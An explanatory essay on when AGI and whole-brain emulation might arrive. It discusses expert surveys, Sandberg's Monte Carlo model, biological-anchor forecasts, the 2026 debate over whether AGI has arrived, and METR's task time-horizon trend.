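David Deutsch, whose principle about universal computers underlies the argument from physics, described two camps in the full version of a 2012 essay, quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One camp held that AGI was impossible and the other that it was imminent, and he wrote that "both were mistaken."

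In the abridged version from the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch argued that AGI "must be possible" because his principle applies to brains too. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought the field lacked a philosophical account of how people create new explanations. This might be a single idea, since whatever humans have and apes lack must be encoded in the fairly small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, saw no sign that it was imminent, and said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

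A person can consistently be certain that AGI is possible in principle and have no date to offer. Deutsch's judgment of the methods has held up less well. He compared the idea of a machine that turns "experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas" to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. Developers have since trained systems on examples and rewards, and in November 2026 one of them, Claude, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Deutsch could reply that a proof is not the kind of explanation he had in mind. But the disagreement would then be about what counts as AGI, and he would have to concede that the methods can produce results.

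The neuroscientist Michael Graziano takes a similar position on uploading. In a 2019 Guardian article, quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading*, he wrote that no laws of physics prevent it but that "it may be centuries before the details are fully worked out". He also said that uploading seems inevitable, given how much interest and effort it attracts. The laws of physics alone don't support that claim, which also requires that the job be tractable, that people keep wanting to do it, and that civilisation last long enough for them to finish. Rahnev (2025), in *Uploading the human mind to a computer*, also expects uploading to happen eventually. He notes that somebody would have to simulate everything the uploaded person's senses normally supply, an obstacle that discussions of scanning tend to neglect.

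### What experts on digital minds expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked the same 67 people whether digital minds are possible in principle and when they might be created. The survey ran in February and March 2025, and its respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. It defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, so both conscious brain simulations and conscious AIs would count. Respondents were asked to consider only minds that originate from Earth and could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

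The first question was how likely it is that digital minds are possible in principle. The mean answer was 86.4%, and the most common was 100%. The table gives the median answers to this question and the later ones.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% |
| By 2100? | 65% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
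| By 2030? | 20% |
| By 2025? | 4.5% |

A person who gave exactly these answers would think it 60% likely that there will be no digital minds by 2040. Of those 60 points, 10 come from doubting that digital minds are possible, 17 from thinking that they are possible but that nobody will ever make one, and 33 from thinking that they will come later. So only a sixth of this person's doubt about 2040 is about whether digital minds are possible in principle. Some of the rest is about whether a catastrophe will happen first, rather than how hard digital minds are to make. Respondents mentioned that barrier far more often than any other.

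At least one respondent reasonably complained that "possible" was ambiguous between logical possibility and possibility under the laws of nature. Fewer things are physically possible than logically possible, so anyone who answered about logical possibility probably gave a higher number than they would have for physical possibility. The 90% may therefore be a little high as an estimate of in-principle feasibility. It also covers only experience, not whether a digital mind could be the same person as someone who was scanned.

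The estimates varied widely between groups. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among researchers on digital minds and among AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and scientists, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The forecasters have the most practice at assigning probabilities to dates, but a sample of seven is too small to support firm conclusions.

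### When neuroscientists expect an emulation

For brain emulation, the best survey is by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*. Between August and October 2024, they collected responses from 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in memory and the rest contributors to a conference on computational neuroscience. They defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species. These were the medians:

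| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date of 2125 is approximate because respondents chose from a list in which the nearest other options were 2095 and 2150.

The same respondents were more cautious about possibility. They gave a median probability of 40% that researchers could in theory emulate an animal, including its memories, from its preserved brain and recordings of other members of its species, and 62% if the researchers also had detailed recordings from that same animal. These answers are hard to reconcile with the dates, because someone who sees a 62% chance that a complete map and good recordings would be enough can hardly be 90% sure of a human emulation by 2200, unless they expect it to come from some other kind of data. Perhaps different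 people account for the different medians, or perhaps respondents thought hard about memory when the question mentioned it but pictured a more generic emulation when choosing years.

A median can also obscure a split in opinion. On the related question of whether a preserved brain keeps enough information to decode at least some memories, the median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, and few were near the median. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded, but the invitation did not mention emulation, so emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to take part.

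McKenzie and colleagues did not ask the brain-preservation practitioners they surveyed when emulation would arrive. They asked for the probability that it would *ever* be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, assuming that technology had reached its limit and the brains were still in storage. The average estimate was 62%. Most practitioners also expected emulation to arrive before the other proposed ways of reviving people already preserved. They did give dates for a different goal, freezing a living human and reviving them in good health. Of the 19 who answered, 15 thought there would be an even chance of this by 2100 at the latest. Those dates don't indicate when emulation will arrive, since a freezing method that does no damage would not require it.

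People who work on emulation expect it sooner than other neuroscientists do. The Allen Institute article puts human emulation a few decades away and fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away, whereas the median neuroscientist did not expect even a worm emulation until 2045. Some of this gap is probably optimism about one's own field, and some may come from using "emulation" in different senses. A model that behaves as flies generally do could be running by 2034 even if no one has made one indistinguishable from a particular fly, and both groups could then claim to have been right.

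Guesses of "centuries" usually rest on how little researchers have managed so far. *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) quotes one such guess for a wiring map the size of a human brain. At the time, the best map of mammalian brain tissue covered 1,700 synapses, and a human brain has about 100 billion times as many. Ten years later, software had found 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 300,000 times as many as in the earlier map. Another increase of roughly that size would be enough for a human brain. People have checked very little of the mouse wiring, and the next 300,000-fold increase will cost far more than the last. Even so, "centuries" now looks too long for the map. The passage's other claim, that a map would be only a first step towards a mind, has held up much better.

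### Sandberg's model

A forecast for emulation has to combine several uncertain things. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, does this by generating random futures and counting how they turn out. An emulation needs enough computing power at a price that some project can pay, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The last of these to arrive sets the date:

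$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\; T_{\text{scanning}},\; T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Each simulated future works like this:

1. The program picks the level of detail that an emulation needs, usually somewhere near the level of ion channels and voltages. This fixes how much computing power is required.
2. It picks a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a curve for the future price of computing that eventually levels off. $T_{\text{hardware}}$ is the first year in which the budget buys enough.
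3. It picks a year within the next thirty when serious work on scanning whole brains begins. Scanning typically succeeds about ten years later, give or take ten.
4. Neuroscience starts in the same year but has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of thirty years, because nobody knows what kind of problem it will turn out to be.

Sandberg simulated 100,000 of these futures. The median arrival date was 2064, half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was last to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware came last, people would see emulated animals for years before the first emulated human. If neuroscience came last, a breakthrough could be sudden, and computers might already be cheap enough to run a great many copies.

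The median date of 2064 counts only the futures in which emulation arrives. Sandberg assumes that brains are computable and that scans can be interpreted, but in 20% of his futures, computers still never became good enough. When he used different historical data on computing, that figure rose to 51%, while the median date among the successful futures moved earlier, to 2059. The first version therefore implies a 40% chance of emulation by 2064 ($0.5 \times 0.8$), and the second only about a 25% chance by 2059 ($0.5 \times 0.49$). Quoting only the median dates would make the second version look more optimistic.

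A small example shows why needing several things at once pushes dates back. Suppose that hardware, scanning and neuroscience each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2060. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$$

or one in eight. To get an even chance overall, each would need a probability of about 79%, since $0.79^3 \approx 0.5$. Three experts could each give 2060 as the likeliest date for their own part of the project, and an emulation by 2060 would still be unlikely.

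But the three are not really independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody soon funds a large brain-mapping project. If so, scanning and neuroscience each have an 80% chance of being ready by 2060, and if not, each has a 20% chance. Taken separately, each still has a 50% chance, but they now tend to succeed or fail together:

$$0.5 \times (0.8 \times 0.8) + 0.5 \times (0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.34$$

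Multiplying by 0.5 for hardware gives 17%, compared with 12.5% before. If all three always succeeded or failed together, the answer would be 50%.

Sandberg includes this kind of dependence by giving scanning and neuroscience the same starting year, but he leaves out another. In his model, the level of detail affects only how much computing is needed. If a brain's chemistry turns out to matter more than expected, scanning and neuroscience will also take longer. Adding that link would make both very early and very late dates more likely. He says the results deserve "a great deal of salt", because they mostly combine his own guesses. The model is more useful for seeing how changing one guess changes the date than for predicting the date.

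### Dating AGI by the brain

Others have since adapted Moravec's method for dating AGI. They usually estimate how many operations a brain performs per second, then calculate how much computing it would take to train a program of that size. They project the price of computing and the budgets of the companies that buy it to estimate when someone could afford the training. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report for the funder Open Philanthropy, put the most likely date at around 2050.

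The first difficulty is estimating the brain's computing power. One respondent to Caviola and Saad assumed that a brain uses about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Simulating its ion channels would take about $10^{22}$, according to the 2008 roadmap for emulation. The first figure measures how much useful work a brain does and the second how much computation is needed to imitate its cells, but either could be mistaken for "the brain's computing power". They differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the choice between them moves the forecast by about 46 years.

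A deeper objection is that the brain is evidence that general intelligence is possible, but not of how much computing power a different design would need. Anyone who could run an emulation could run an AGI, so AGI needs at most as much computing power as the least demanding emulation, and might need far less. This limit applies only to running an AGI, not to finding a design for one, which could take any number of failed attempts. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called dating AGI from biology "the trick that never works". The phrase comes up in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, where readers discuss a retrospective on Cotra's report. One reader had suspected that such dates were too early because forecasters hoped to live to see AGI, but now thinks the bias ran the other way.

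By the $10^{15}$ estimate, one current AI processor does as much computation as a brain. Knowing only that would have helped very little in predicting when programs running on such chips would start proving theorems.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In early 2026, *Nature* published a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, arguing that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. But they argue that we judge other people's intelligence from their conversation and their solutions to problems, without looking inside their heads, and that we credit people with it on much weaker evidence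 than language models now provide. They say that asking more of a machine is a bias in favour of humans.

They apply the same reasoning to particular objections. Language models don't set their own goals, but an Oracle of Delphi that only answered questions, always correctly, would be intelligent without setting goals either. The models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. The models also need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level can play as well as one who took a single year.

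Tim Maudlin, who used an imaginary table of replies against Penrose, uses a similar table to attack the definition. He argues that a big enough table could produce the right response to any typed question, but nobody would call it intelligent. He adds that we infer intelligence in other people partly because we know they produce their answers much as we do, and we know that computers don't. This is a reasonable point about the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", but it doesn't count against AGI defined as a standard of performance, which a working table would meet.

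The philosopher Daniel Story raises a stronger objection. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it biased to count human tasks that involve moving about in the world, which is inconsistent. Today's language models fall well short if those tasks count, so the claim that AGI has arrived must be about a shorter list that leaves them out. Much of the argument over whether AGI arrived in 2026 is about which tasks to count, and two people could reach different answers while agreeing about everything the machines can do.

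### Task length and the record of forecasts

The evaluation group METR avoids the word "AGI" by measuring how long a task a model can handle. Its staff take tasks that skilled people have also done, or for which they can estimate how long people would need, and find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this "time horizon" was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in a little over 22 months:

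$$27 \times 2^{22.4/3.6} \approx 2{,}000$$

That would be the autumn of 2028. The calculation forecasts near-term feasibility with its main assumption made explicit, unlike most predicted dates. But it applies only to the kind of task that METR measured, which is largely software, and to a success rate of 50%.

Models have done less well on some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when a program can check them. These results are evidence against the claim that machines now match people at everything. They are weaker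 evidence against the claim that AGI has arrived by the standard of a well-educated adult, since most well-educated adults couldn't design a useful AI evaluation either.

The early record gives reason to doubt such forecasts. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* includes Herbert Simon's claim in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. The archive collects failed predictions, so it can't show how often forecasters were right, but Simon and Minsky were leading figures in the field and they were wrong by decades.

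Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, underestimating the speed of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecast was also too low. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

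Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports more accurate forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on most of the other tests, with one clear miss on cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and models scored 82%. So forecasters predicted particular scores reasonably well some months ahead.

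The early forecasters believed that machine intelligence was possible, but they had no working method to extrapolate from, so they guessed how long it would take to discover one. Recent forecasters have been extending trends in methods that already work, which is much easier. This difference is a reason to give Simon's and Minsky's failures less weight when judging forecasts of AGI today, but it doesn't justify less caution about human brain emulation, which still lacks a known way to infer what a synapse does from how it looks.

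### Why emulation has fallen behind

Some people once expected emulation to be a route to AGI, and Chalmers's argument that AI would come "before long" relied on that route. Most now expect AGI to come first. Caviola and Saad asked how likely it was that the first digital minds would precede AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5%. Some respondents said that AGI seemed close and whole brain emulation far away, or that the incentives to build AGI are stronger. One suggested that people had expected digital minds to come first before language models appeared, and questioned whether anything had justified the reversal.

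AGI is likely to arrive before emulation because AI developers can use any design that works and can test a new one in hours or days. People building an emulation have to match the brain's particular design, which is undocumented, and most of their experiments involve living tissue. The order could still change if AI progress stopped for decades, but no evidence as of 2026 suggests that it will.

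AI might bring emulation forward, since it is already speeding up at least one science. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had up to late 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI research is also unusually easy for AI to speed up, because its experiments run on computers.

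Sandberg's formula helps in thinking about the rest. Suppose that, without help from AI, scanning would take 15 years and neuroscience 40, with both starting now and the hardware ready in time. Emulation would arrive in 40 years. If AI made the neuroscience ten times faster, it would take 4 years, but emulation would still take 15 because of the scanning. Making the neuroscience a hundred times faster would not bring emulation any sooner. AI can help a great deal with correcting the tracing of neurons, which mostly involves looking at images. It can't directly make an existing microscope collect light or electrons faster, but it might design a better one, and a richer economy could afford to build thirty thousand microscopes.

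Parts of the neuroscience would also be hard to speed up. An experiment on how an animal's synapses change over a month of learning takes at least a month. Laboratories can study a thousand animals at once, but they can't shorten the month, and they may need the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. A good enough simulation of the chemistry might replace some of these experiments, once researchers had tested it against enough real ones.

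The neuroscientists whose median estimate was 2125 answered in 2024, before AI had solved any famous open problem in mathematics, and Sandberg built his model a decade earlier. That date is probably too late if AI systems can soon do most scientific work that isn't physical, but it could easily be too early if they can't or if nobody pays for the microscopes.
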